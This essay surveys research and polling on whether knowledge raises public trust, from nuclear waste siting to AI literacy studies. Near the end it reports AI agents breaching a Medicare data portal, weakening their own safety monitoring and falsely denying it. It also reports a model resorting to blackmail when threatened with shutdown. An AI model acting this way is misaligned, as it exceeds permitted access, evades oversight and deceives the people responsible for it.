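Sweden and Finland found willing hosts for the kind of waste Nevada rejected. In the early 1980s, Swedish protesters blocked test drilling by the nuclear waste company, SKB, which then began asking for volunteers. Two northern municipalities, Storuman and Malå, studied the proposal and voted no in referendums in 1995 and 1997, and SKB left. Two others that already had nuclear plants, Östhammar and Oskarshamn, let SKB investigate further, and in 2009 it chose Östhammar as the site. Swedish law gave the municipality a veto that the government could override only in narrow circumstances, and a national waste fund paid for the municipality's advisers and for environmental groups to examine the plans. Östhammar's council approved the plan in 2020, and the government approved it in 2022.

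The council of Eurajoki, a Finnish municipality that also had reactors, voted 20 to 7 to accept a repository in 2000, and parliament endorsed the decision the next year. Finnish municipalities can veto a repository. In the United States, Congress overrode Nevada's formal objection to the Yucca Mountain repository in 2002, and the site still has no waste.

It is hard to tell whether consent created trust in the towns that said yes, because residents had lived beside reactors for decades and many worked in them. They knew the industry, depended on it, and already had its waste stored on the surface nearby. Money also helped, since SKB agreed to fund local development in both Swedish finalists. The veto helped too, because when Storuman voted no and SKB left, other municipalities could see that taking part in a study did not commit them to anything.

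### What differed

| Case | Who ran it | Did opponents have a formal voice? | Could the public stop the project? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austrian debates | Government | Yes, but the government wrote its own report | Only later, by referendum |
| Swedish study circles | Educational associations, with state money | Yes | No |
| Nevada advertisements | Industry | No | No |
| South Korean deliberation | Independent committee | Yes | Yes, by the president's promise |
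| Swedish and Finnish siting | Waste companies, under state regulators | Yes | Yes, by local veto |

Austria and Sweden let both sides speak in the 1970s, and that did not guarantee support. An independent organiser was not essential either, because the waste companies ran their own search. The clearest difference, shown in the last column, is that where people accepted a project, they could also have refused it. This fits the one piece of good news that impressed Slovic's students, as well as the requests for control in Nevada. But Austrians also had the power to refuse and used it, so giving people that power can't be relied on to win their acceptance.

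Five cases cannot prove more than this. They differ in country, decade and question, and the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl happened between some of them. Nobody assigned vetoes to towns at random, and authorities may offer a real choice mainly where they expect to win. Kreisky expected to win and was wrong, while SKB perhaps expected to win and was right. Writers on risk also remember spectacular failures like Nevada better than dull leaflets that did some good.

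### Why has support risen?

Americans have become much more favourable to nuclear power in the past decade without any campaign like Nevada's. In Gallup's polls, support rose from 44% in 2016 to 61% in 2025. Pew found that the share who wanted more nuclear plants rose from 43% in 2020 to 59% in 2025. Part of this rise is a recovery, because Gallup had recorded 62% support in 2010, the year before the Fukushima accident in Japan.

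Analysts usually credit renewed support for nuclear power to energy prices, worry about climate change and the shock to gas supplies after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In Japan, a poll by the newspaper Asahi Shimbun in early 2023, when electricity bills were high, found majority support for restarting reactors for the first time since the Fukushima accident. The Japanese public had learned more about reactor accidents than almost any other, but doing without reactors had become more expensive.

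Bisconti Research, an American firm that has long polled for the nuclear industry, however, reports that people who feel very well informed about nuclear energy are the most likely to favour it. But these people rated their own knowledge, and they may feel well informed because they like nuclear power. Knowledge could explain the rise in support only if it also increased over the same years, and no test of the public's knowledge shows that it did.

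## Does learning about AI make people trust it more?

Most research on AI knowledge and trust is only a few years old, and much of it has the same weakness as Bisconti's polling on nuclear power, in that researchers asked people how much they knew instead of testing them. This matters because people who say they know a lot about AI tend to trust it more, but people who score well on a test about AI are often less keen to use it.

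### A survey of 47 countries

The largest survey is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Melbourne and KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that partly funded it. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The results appear at first to support the deficit model. People with some training or education in AI were almost twice as likely to trust it as people with none. Among employees, trust in AI at work correlated with self-rated knowledge, self-rated skill and training at 0.23 to 0.45, compared with an average of 0.08 between knowledge and attitudes in the older surveys about science.

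Gillespie and colleagues then fitted a structural equation model, a set of linked regressions, to estimate how strongly each of four factors predicts trust when the others stay the same. Confidence in AI governance is the belief that current laws make AI safe and that governments, companies, universities and hospitals will use it in the public interest. Knowledge combines people's ratings of their own understanding of AI and skill with it, and whether they have had training. The other two factors are the benefits people expect and the risks that concern them. In the same model, trust predicts acceptance, meaning approval of AI's use in society, with a strength of 0.43.

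| Factor | Link with trust | Direct link with acceptance | Link with acceptance through trust | Total link with acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in AI governance | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Expected benefits | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Knowledge, skill and training | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Concern about risks | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.03 | −0.08 |

(The fourth column multiplies each factor's link with trust by 0.43, and the last column adds the two before it.)

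The coefficients are standardised, so they express every factor in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores spread. If a campaign raised an average person's knowledge by one standard deviation, above that of 84% of the public, and changed nothing else, the model predicts that their trust would rise by 0.11 standard deviations, from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. For an equal rise in confidence in AI governance, it predicts a move to the 73rd percentile. To reach the 73rd percentile through knowledge alone, the person would have to gain 5.6 standard deviations (0.62 ÷ 0.11) and would then know more than all but about one person in a hundred million.

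That example treats the coefficients as effects, which they may not be. Gillespie and colleagues write of "drivers" of trust, but they questioned each person only once, and they warn in their appendix against inferring causes from such data. People who already trust AI may conclude that its regulators are doing a decent job. The two measures also overlap. Someone who agrees that current laws make AI safe has nearly said that AI is safe, and safety is part of the trust score. The model explains 79% of the variation in trust, far more than is usual for attitude surveys, which suggests that people were partly answering the same question twice.

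A defender of the deficit model could fairly object that the figure for knowledge, 0.11, might be too low. If learning about AI leads people to expect more from it, and they trust it more as a result, the statistical model counts that gain under expected benefits and none of it under knowledge. However, hardly any of this knowledge was tested. The only objective questions were whether social media, virtual assistants and facial recognition use AI.

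Gillespie and colleagues had surveyed 17 of the countries in late 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, which allows a rough check on changes over time. By late 2024, the share of employees there who used AI at work had risen from 54% to 67%, while average willingness to rely on AI had fallen from 4.3 to 4.0 on a seven-point scale. Self-rated knowledge was flat on average, but it rose in some countries and fell in others. Trust did not hold up best where knowledge rose, as it should have if knowledge builds trust. In Brazil, knowledge rose by half a point on a five-point scale and willingness to rely on AI fell by 0.6, while in South Korea knowledge fell by 0.4 and willingness did not change. Across the 17 countries, the published averages give a correlation of about −0.15 between the two changes, which is indistinguishable from zero in so small a group. This is weak evidence because different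 people answered in each year, but it does not support the deficit model.

AI training is also more common among people with high incomes, 70% of whom had some AI training or education, compared with 18% of people with low incomes. Among high earners, 92% were interested in learning more about AI, compared with 42% of low earners. High earners were also twice as likely to trust AI, perhaps because they have jobs in which AI helps them. People who dislike AI also seldom volunteer for a course on it.

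### Does AI appeal more to people who know less?

Most people expect those who know more about AI to want to use it more. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), Tully, Longoni and Appel asked four groups, including business students and LinkedIn users, whether this was true, and between 64% and 74% said yes. All 36 executives they surveyed at a European insurance company would have aimed new AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

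Tully and colleagues then ran seven studies of receptivity, or readiness to use AI, and found mostly the opposite. In all but the first, participants took a multiple-choice test with either 25 questions that the researchers compiled or 17 that chatbots wrote, one for each of Long and Magerko's competencies. The last column of the table shows how much receptivity changed with each extra correct answer.

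| Study | Participants | Measure of receptivity | Change per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 countries | Share of people with favourable views of AI products | (no test) |
| 2 | 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use a chatbot for written assignments, 1 to 5 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 401 online workers | Use of five kinds of AI tool in the past six months, 1 to 5 | −0.09 |
| 4 | 1,006 Americans | Preference for AI over a person in 5 tasks, 1 to 7 | −0.10 |
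| 5 | 1,000 online participants | General readiness to adopt AI, 1 to 7 | −0.04 |
| 6 | 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a person in 26 tasks, 1 to 7 | −0.05 |
| 7 | 1,006 consumers | The same preference, in 10 tasks that need human qualities | −0.12 |
| 7 | (the same study) | The same preference, in 10 tasks that do not | +0.08 |

The first study is the weakest. It measures literacy with an index of AI talent built from job titles, programming activity and course records, so it describes a country's specialists better than its general public. People in countries with more talent viewed AI less favourably, but those countries also tend to be richer, and the link shrank by two fifths once the researchers allowed for income, schooling and life expectancy. One of the four survey statements was about whether people trusted companies that use AI as much as other companies, and agreement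 with it was also lower in countries with more talent.

In the second study, students chose how much they would use a chatbot, from not at all to handing in its text unchanged. Those who scored lower on the test were willing to use it more. About 42% of the students failed an attention check, but excluding them did not change the conclusion. In the third study, people with higher scores reported having used AI tools less, even though they were more willing to adopt new technology in general. That finding conflicts with the Melbourne survey, in which over 80% of people with AI training used AI regularly, compared with fewer than half of those without it. The Melbourne researchers measured training and self-rated understanding, while Tully and colleagues counted correct answers.

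The fourth study had the best sample, matched to the American population by age, sex, ethnicity and region. Participants said whether they would rather have a person or an AI do things such as invent a recipe or a funny story. Test scores typically differed from the average by about 4.6 answers, and a fairly well-informed person, who scored that far above average, rated AI about half a point lower than an average person did. The published statistics imply a correlation of about −0.32, which is strong for this field and means that test scores and preferences share roughly 10% of their variation.

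Tully and colleagues think AI appeals more to people who know less about it because someone who doesn't know how a program can write a joke feels they are watching magic, and enjoys it. In the fourth study, they asked participants to rate statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". People with lower AI literacy scores agreed more, and people who agreed more had a stronger preference for AI. But the researchers estimate that this sense of magic explains only 0.01 to 0.03 of the 0.10 link between low literacy and preference for AI, so most of the link must come from something else. In the fifth study, they added a measure of awe. Magic and awe together accounted for the whole link, but the link was much weaker in that study, with a correlation of only about −0.07.

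The fifth study also has the results most favorable to the deficit model. People who scored higher on the test feared AI's effect on humanity less (a correlation of about −0.11) and thought AI more capable (about 0.15). In a follow-up to the sixth study, higher scorers also thought that using AI was more ethical. Literacy campaigners might hope to improve all of these attitudes, but the links were small, and people who knew more were still less inclined to hand tasks to AI.

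The seventh study helps explain this. The researchers paired tasks from the same line of work, one needing human qualities and one not. In journalism, the tasks were writing an opinion piece and checking facts and sources. Some participants rated only the first kind of task and some only the second. People who knew less about AI were again more willing to use it for tasks needing human qualities, while people who knew more were more willing to use it for the others. Well-informed people also distinguished more between the two kinds of task. The two sets of ratings differed by about 1.7 points among people one standard deviation above the average test score, and by about 0.6 among people one standard deviation below it. Long and Magerko hoped that literacy would have this effect, helping people decide which tasks to trust to AI.

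Careless answers could produce part of the same pattern. Someone who clicks at random gets a low test score and gives middling ratings whatever the task. Tully and colleagues excluded people who failed attention checks in most of the studies, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

Tully and colleagues measured literacy but did not teach it, so their results don't show what a course would do. They suggest that demystifying AI, one purpose of President Trump's order on AI education, may make it less attractive. They advise companies selling to less informed customers to promote an "aura of magic" around their products, but add that companies should not exploit such people. If a company followed this advice and also paid for literacy courses, the courses would undermine its marketing.

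### Experiments that teach

In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), Fan, Ge and colleagues taught 274 American adults about AI and asked how much they trusted it before and after. About half worked through an interactive tutorial in which they played a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, during its training. They predicted the next word in a text, copied good answers to questions and picked which of two answers a reward system would rate higher, while an on-screen score rose or fell. The other participants watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI.

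Trust in AI, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 5.13 to 4.70 among people who did the tutorial and from 4.91 to 4.54 among people who watched the video. The falls of 0.43 and 0.37 are too close to tell apart. The experiment can't show whether the lessons lowered trust, because everyone in it had a lesson about AI. Trust might have fallen just as much among people who did a puzzle instead, perhaps because a survey about AI brings the problems of AI to mind. Fan and colleagues suspect that trust fell because both lessons mentioned AI's limitations, which is plausible but untested. McPhetres and colleagues did include a comparison group in their experiment on GM food, and taught it about nutrition instead.

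The tutorial did make people less likely to give in to a chatbot's requests. Each participant talked to a chatbot that tried to get them to donate to Save the Children, hand over money for no particular reason, or book a featured hotel. The odds of giving in were 42% lower in the tutorial group than in the video group. The drop in the share of people who gave in is smaller. If half of the video group had given in, about 37% of the tutorial group would have. The true reduction in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 65%.

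Among participants who paid anything, the tutorial group gave the charity more on average than the video group did ($71.81 against $62.54) and gave the chatbot with no cause less ($43.18 against $60.82), although each average rests on a few dozen people at most. The tutorial group also rated the hotel chatbot as more ethical than the video group did. So the tutorial may have made people better at telling one request from another, even though it left them no more trusting of AI in general. It included examples of manipulation and showed how a chatbot uses emotional appeals, so it may have worked mainly as a warning about persuasion. Fan and colleagues did not test how much anyone had learned, but the tutorial group rated its own AI literacy at 55 out of 70 and the video group at 51.

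Other trials have looked at whether people follow AI advice too readily. In 2022, Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin gave people different tutorials on machine learning before they made decisions with the help of a model's predictions. An interactive tutorial about that model reduced over-reliance where the model performed badly, but only among people who were good at the task. Even after the tutorial, people who were bad at the task could not tell when the advice was wrong.

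Trust has risen in trials that taught people about an algorithm's decision affecting them. René Kizilcec reported one in 2016, from an online course in which an algorithm adjusted the marks students gave each other. Students who received a lower mark than they expected trusted the system less, unless they had read a short explanation of how it worked. A longer explanation with more of the underlying data removed this benefit. Tully and colleagues cite a similar result from 2022, in which people whom an algorithm had turned down for a service were less dissatisfied if they knew what the algorithm was for.

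These are modest successes for information. The students had a grievance, and the explanation gave them a reason to think their mark was not arbitrary. A general course on AI can't do that for decisions its students have yet to face. Such a course may not even teach how AI works. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026) cites a review of 126 school activities on machine learning. Among the tasks in which a model learns from labelled examples, almost 60% involved only using a model, by pressing buttons or putting a finished model to work. Pupils who do this become more familiar with AI without learning much about it. Haritz and colleagues want teachers to aim for calibrated trust, and note that knowledge tends to lower trust in systems whose workings people cannot see. They propose a teaching method but present no new data on whether it changes trust.

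None of these trials is as thorough as McPhetres's trial on GM food. Until someone runs an equivalent trial for AI, the claim that learning about AI increases trust in it rests mostly on surveys.

### Use without trust

People might also come to trust AI by using it, without being taught about it. A survey project covering more than 4,000 people in seven countries found that those who used generative AI (systems that produce text or images) to look up science tended to trust it more and know more about it. But people who distrust a chatbot have little reason to ask it about science, so the trust may have come first.

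In *Exploring Trust and Literacy in Engagement With Generative AI*, Agergaard, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) analysed 2024 survey answers from the project's 514 Danish participants, all adults. Only 18% agreed that they could trust generative AI, and 14% called it reliable. The researchers compared 29 survey answers using a method that keeps a link between two answers only if the other 27 cannot account for it. Experience with ChatGPT and three similar tools had no remaining link with trust or with knowledge of AI. The method discards weak links, and with a sample this size it may have discarded some real ones, but any effect of experience on trust was evidently not large.

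Knowledge was linked to trust, but the direction depended on the fact. People who thought generative AI reliable were more likely to believe, wrongly, that it draws only on trustworthy sources. People who found it welcoming were more likely to know, correctly, that a chatbot takes the earlier conversation into account. If these links are causal, a course that corrected the mistake about sources would lower some people's trust, while a course on how chatbots follow a conversation might raise it. Both courses would count as AI literacy, and their average effect on trust would be near zero.

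*Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026) compares Denmark and Romania, the EU countries with the highest and lowest use of generative AI. In 2025, 48.4% of Danes and 17.8% of Romanians had used it in the previous three months, according to the EU's statistical office. Yet trust in AI was 3.8 out of 7 in Denmark and 4.1 in Romania, and people in the two countries rated their own knowledge of AI identically.

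This comparison is weaker than it seems. The trust scores come from the Melbourne survey, so they are not independent evidence, and the ranking on AI use is reversed in that survey, where 62% of Romanians and 57% of Danes used some kind of AI at least every few months. Its Romanian participants were also better educated than its Danish ones. A separate EU poll found that 86% of Danes and 55% of Romanians had a positive view of robots and AI at work. Lucau and colleagues also report more useful figures from Denmark alone. The share of Danes using generative AI privately rose from 33% in October 2023 to 62% in December 2025. By the end of that period, an index of AI literacy had also risen, while an index of trust in AI had stayed at 0.41.

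One experiment suggests that people can rely on AI even while distrusting it. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people to decide on the budget for a flood barrier in an invented city. Participants first read a recommendation from experts and then talked to a chatbot that argued against it. Most of those who had approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation. People who rated their own AI literacy higher trusted the chatbot's competence less but followed its advice more.

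Yazan and colleagues wrote the story so that neither the experts nor the chatbot was right, so following the chatbot was not a mistake. But the result is a reason for caution about what a poll on trust can reveal. People who think they understand AI may take more of its advice because they feel able to handle it safely. Because participants rated their own literacy, this could be the same overconfidence about knowledge that Light and Fernbach found among opponents of scientific consensus, but in people who use the technology. Overreliance on AI also causes practical problems. In the Melbourne survey, two thirds of employees who used AI had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% had made mistakes at work because of AI.

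### Why are AI experts more hopeful?

The best-known evidence for the deficit model is that people who know most about AI like it most. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) compared 5,410 American adults with 1,013 experts drawn from authors and speakers at AI conferences. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public, and 47% were more excited than concerned, compared with 11% of the public.

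As with the gap over medical care and schools, greater knowledge is only one possible explanation, alongside self-selection and self-interest. In the Pew survey, 76% of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. Both groups could be right, since an engineer whose skills are in demand and a call-centre worker may both understand a forecast correctly and disagree about whether it is good news.

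The experts all know a great deal about AI, so their disagreements help to separate these explanations. In the expert sample, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. A difference in knowledge is unlikely to explain this gap, since the women speak at AI conferences just as the men do. Something else must separate them, such as experience of the industry or a different sense of who will benefit.

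Experts expect more good from AI than the public does, but they have nearly as little confidence in the companies that make it. Some 55% of experts and 59% of the public had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Experts differed more by employer, with about six in ten at universities giving that answer compared with about four in ten at private companies. Experts in companies may be loyal to their employers, or they may have seen safety work that outsiders haven't.

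## What else shapes trust in AI, and is more trust the right goal?

AI experts expect AI to do a lot of good but still doubt the companies that make it. Several polls in 2026 asked separately about AI, its makers and the officials who oversee them.

### Whom do people distrust?

Few Americans simply accept what a chatbot tells them. In a March Quinnipiac University Poll, 21% said they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, while 76% said only some of the time or hardly ever. The share who do not trust AI at all rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026, according to Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026).

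People also tend to distrust the companies that make AI. Morning Consult found that people who distrusted AI companies outnumbered those who trusted them by 14 percentage points, and by 18 points for large technology companies. In a CNBC and Generation Lab poll reported by TechSpot, at least 65% of people aged 18 to 34 distrusted each of nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted, at 35%.

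In February, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults about companies and the government in the same terms, and the government came out worse:

| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
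| | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

The total for the government moved by five points, but the parties switched places. Republicans were 16 points more doubtful than Democrats under a Democratic president, and Democrats were 13 points more doubtful than Republicans under a Republican one. Democrats did not lose their knowledge of AI in those two years, so most of the change must reflect who is in office, as it did with trust in the CDC. This is a problem for literacy campaigns because confidence in AI governance was by far the strongest predictor of trust in the Melbourne survey, and a course can do little to change who is in office.

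### What is the distrust about?

Concerns about jobs come up most often. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) reports that 71% of adults in Pew's June survey expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades, up from 64% in 2024. Two-thirds of workers expect AI to make working life worse by eliminating jobs and putting more pressure on workers, according to Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence*.

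AP-NORC and YouGov (2026) both found worry about the speed of AI development among Democrats and Republicans. In YouGov's poll, 71% of Democrats, 59% of independents and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly.

Other complaints concern power and consent. Only 5% of Americans told Quinnipiac that the people and organisations leading AI development represent their interests, while 47% said they do not and 46% did not know enough to say. In an older British survey, reported in UKAuthority's *Survey shows concerns in public attitudes towards AI*, half the respondents felt that decisions about AI did not represent their views and values. Stewart and Tanner (2026) argue in *Policy—not PR—will determine Gen Z's trust in AI* that history also matters, because many of the companies selling AI built social media, which most Americans think has been bad for the country.

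A lesson on how models work does not address these complaints. Someone who learns that a chatbot predicts the next word still doesn't know whether her employer will replace her with it, or whether she will have any say. People in the GM food discussion groups asked much the same questions about who benefits and who decides, which knowledge of genetics did not answer either.

A defender of the deficit model can reply that some worries do depend on facts. In Pew's February survey, 71% thought AI would make their personal information less secure, and a good course could show people which chatbots keep their conversations and how to prevent that. This reply works better for privacy than for jobs, where specialists themselves disagree. Stewart and Tanner note that mass job losses have not yet appeared in the research and that most experts are unsure what will happen, and an honest teacher would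 have to say so.

Lack of skill does not explain much of the reluctance to use AI either. About half of American adults never use a chatbot. When Pew Research Center asked them why, six in ten cited lack of interest as a major reason, and fewer than a third cited not knowing how. So training in how to use a chatbot would remove a major obstacle for at most one adult in six.

### Do people who know more object less?

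Quinnipiac asked its 1,397 respondents how much they felt they knew about AI, and the answers split in two directions:

| Self-rated knowledge of AI | Very concerned about AI | Hardly ever trust its information | Its leaders do not represent me | Don't know enough to say whether they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 50% | 25% | 64% | 27% |
| A good amount | 39% | 20% | 55% | 36% |
| Just some | 35% | 25% | 43% | 50% |
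| Hardly anything | 31% | 44% | 29% | 69% |

People who felt they knew least were the most likely to dismiss AI's answers, which fits the deficit model. But they were also the least likely to be very concerned about AI or to feel unrepresented by its leaders. The top row is based on roughly 200 people, so each of its figures could be off by about nine points, but the gaps between the top and bottom rows are about twice that or more.

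The column on representation needs careful reading because the well informed are more likely to have an opinion about whether AI's leaders represent them. Among people who took a position, about nine in ten or more in every group said the leaders did not, so the well informed are not more hostile on this point.

The best recent evidence for the deficit model comes from a November 2025 NORC survey on trust in AI's information. In that survey, 61% of people with a degree said they had some or a lot of trust, compared with 41% of those who had not gone beyond high school. The figure was 80% among people who used AI every day in their personal lives and 20% among those who never did. Some of this gap must exist because people who trust a tool use it more. Income may matter too, since trust rose from 35% among the poorest households to 58% among the richest. The NORC question also covered only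 AI's answers. In Britain, EY's *UK embraces AI at scale* (2026) found that scepticism was often highest among frequent users. Jack Stilgoe, who co-wrote King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*, said that even the people who use AI most are ambivalent about it.

Changes over time are no clearer. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who call themselves knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% between 2025 and 2026, but it was still higher than in 2024, so the drop alone doesn't refute the deficit model. Among adults under 30, however, trust fell from 30% to 20% in a single year.

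All these people rated their own knowledge. Mathematicians are a better test because they can check AI's work in their own field. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark, because solving a problem is only a proxy for understanding, which is what mathematicians want. Teaching them more about what AI can do would not have answered this objection.

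Younger mathematicians had a more personal worry. MIT researchers Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026). About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results. Worried people may have been more likely to reply, so the figure for the whole profession is uncertain. But the fear depends on believing that AI is good at mathematics, because a student who thought its proofs were worthless would have less reason to worry about being replaced.

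There are two objections to using mathematicians as a test. The first is that they may know little about machine learning, but neither of their complaints is about how the models work. The second is that they have careers and status to protect, but so do the AI experts whose optimism the deficit model cites as evidence, and in both cases self-interest is different from ignorance. The mathematicians' example shows only that informed people can accept everything a company claims about its system and still object to what the company does with it.

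### Did the incidents of 2026 lower trust?

Public trust in AI may depend partly on how its makers behave. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) misbehaving, most of them from May or June. In June, one agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, but the Australian government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). On 20 October, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI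 says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company had no satisfying explanation.

Trust asymmetry predicts that such news should do lasting damage. The delay in telling Australia could do more damage than the breach itself, because it bears on honesty. The prediction is plausible, but no published poll seems to have tested it by asking comparable people the same question about trust before and after these disclosures.

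The nearest thing is a panel survey, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which interviewed 1,241 Americans in February and March and again in June and July. The share who expected AI to harm the country barely changed (42%, then 39%), as did the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate it (65%, then 68%). Opposition to a data centre in their own area rose from 49% to 61%. But the survey had no question about trust, and it ended two months before Australians heard about the breach.

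After reports that AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers during internal testing, YouGov asked Britons who was most responsible for such incidents. Most (56%) chose the company that built the system, while 14% chose its individual engineers and 8% the government. The question measured blame, and people can blame a company they never trusted.

The timing is another reason not to give the incidents too much weight. Morning Consult's nine-point rise in outright distrust was complete by May, before OpenAI's disclosures, so something else soured people on AI in 2025 and early 2026. Worry about speed did not grow much. AP-NORC's September figure was within a point of the 63% Pew found in February, though the two polls differ in method.

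Pollsters could have properly tested the effect of the news by comparing Australians with New Zealanders before and after it, much as Kolodinsky and Lusk compared Vermont with other states. A second test could separate the effect of the misconduct from the effect of admitting it. In the vaccine experiments, openness about drawbacks lowered acceptance but raised trust in the authorities. Publishing its failures may likewise have raised trust in OpenAI, while the late notice to Australia may have lowered it, though nobody has measured either effect.

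### Trust or trustworthiness?

The British philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued since *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 lectures for the BBC, that trust does good only when it is deserved, yet most of these polls are written up as though higher trust were good news. The clients of Bernard Madoff, the American financier who stole billions from his investors, trusted him a great deal, and more trust would have cost them more money. Aiming for more trust in general is therefore a mistake. The goal should be for people to be able to trust only those who deserve it.

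O'Neill also points out that people trust someone to do something in particular. A parent may trust a teacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus. Long and Magerko observed the same about AI.

An institution can be trustworthy and offer evidence of it, but other people decide whether to trust it. Publishing more documents may not help, since evidence is useful only to people who can understand and check it. O'Neill thinks one good kind of evidence is for an institution to make itself vulnerable to the people whose trust it wants, as a shop does when it promises to accept returns without asking questions.

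For an AI company, the equivalent of the shop's promise would be legal liability for damage, or a regulator with the power to switch a system off. The public seems to agree. YouGov found that 64% of Britons wanted companies to be legally liable for damage their AI causes, and only 24% favoured leaving the industry to regulate itself. In UKAuthority's survey, 88% thought it important that government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product. People can want such measures without being hostile to AI. Among the Americans in Annenberg's summer survey who used AI most, 63% thought the government had done too little to regulate it.

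The difficulty with O'Neill's argument is that somebody has to judge the evidence, and hardly anyone can read a safety evaluation of a new model. The public therefore needs an intermediary it already trusts, as the Czech public had its doctors. In the United States, the obvious intermediary is the government, but two-thirds of adults doubt it on this subject. Trustworthy institutions also sometimes fail to win trust, as the history of vaccines shows. O'Neill can accept this, since she condemns misplaced distrust as much as misplaced trust, but it means that becoming trustworthy isn't always enough to gain the public's trust.

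### What would the right amount of trust be?

Engineers reached a similar position from work on autopilots and factory controls. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See say that poorly calibrated trust leads either to misuse, as when a pilot trusts the autopilot too much and stops watching the instruments, or to disuse, as when an operator trusts a working alarm too little and switches it off. They also want trust to have good resolution, meaning that it changes when the system's reliability changes.

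How much a person should rely on AI depends on the stakes as well as on how often it is right, so well-calibrated trust does not always mean more use. Suppose a chatbot's answer saves half an hour if it is right and wastes five hours if it is wrong. If p is the chance that it is right, relying on it without checking saves time on average only when 0.5 × p is greater than 5 × (1 − p), so p must be above about 91%. If a mistake wastes only half an hour, the threshold drops to 50%. A person who correctly believes that the chatbot is right four times in five should check its answer in the first case and use it unchecked in the second.

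Almost half of the respondents to Quinnipiac's poll said they could trust AI's information "only some of the time", and Quinnipiac counted them as having little trust. But that may be the right answer for someone who asks a chatbot about both state capitals and the side effects of a rare drug. A poll that measures trust but not reliability can't show whether people trust AI too much or too little. Both errors can also occur in the same population, since many employees in the Melbourne survey relied on AI's output without checking it, while other people refuse to use AI.

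Calibration has limits as a goal. It requires feedback, and a user who never finds out that an answer was wrong can't learn from the mistake. It also suits systems better than companies. A chatbot's errors can be counted, but its owner's intention to keep promises can't be measured that way, so trust in the owner has to rest on O'Neill's demand for vulnerability instead.

### The case that distrust is costly

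The case for raising trust begins with the harm distrust can do. Some people died partly because Germany closed its nuclear reactors, and some Black men died partly because they avoided medical care after Tuskegee. When Quinnipiac asked Americans to imagine an AI tool proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, only 3% said they would rely on it alone, and 81% wanted AI and a human together. However, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The losses came mainly where the AI was better, because people overruled it when it was right. If the tool is as accurate as the question stipulates, adding a human could mean that some patients miss an early diagnosis.

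Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs the education company DeepLearning.AI, makes this case most directly in *Why People Don't Trust AI and What To Do About It*. He cites a survey by the public relations firm Edelman in which 49% of Americans rejected the growing use of AI and 17% embraced it, compared with 10% and 54% in China. Ng expects distrust to slow the adoption of useful tools, lead local opponents to block projects (protests in Indiana ended Google's plan for a data centre), and create anger that produces laws holding back development. In Britain, Gilbert and Zandermann (2025) make a related argument in *What the UK Thinks About AI*, written for the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that wants public trust both to be justified and to speed up adoption.

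Ng puts much of the blame on his own industry. He writes that leading companies have compared their products to nuclear weapons to make them seem powerful, and part of the public has concluded that AI could end the world. He also objects to coverage of an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude resorted to blackmail when threatened with shutdown. He writes that skilled researchers had worked hard to corner the model, but many viewers thought it did this on its own.

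Exaggerated warnings about AI mislead people just as exaggerated promises do, and a person who refuses good medical advice because of a misreported experiment is worse off. The burden of misplaced distrust may fall on those with the fewest alternatives, since NORC found trust lowest in the poorest households, where a free and competent answer to a medical or legal question would be worth most.

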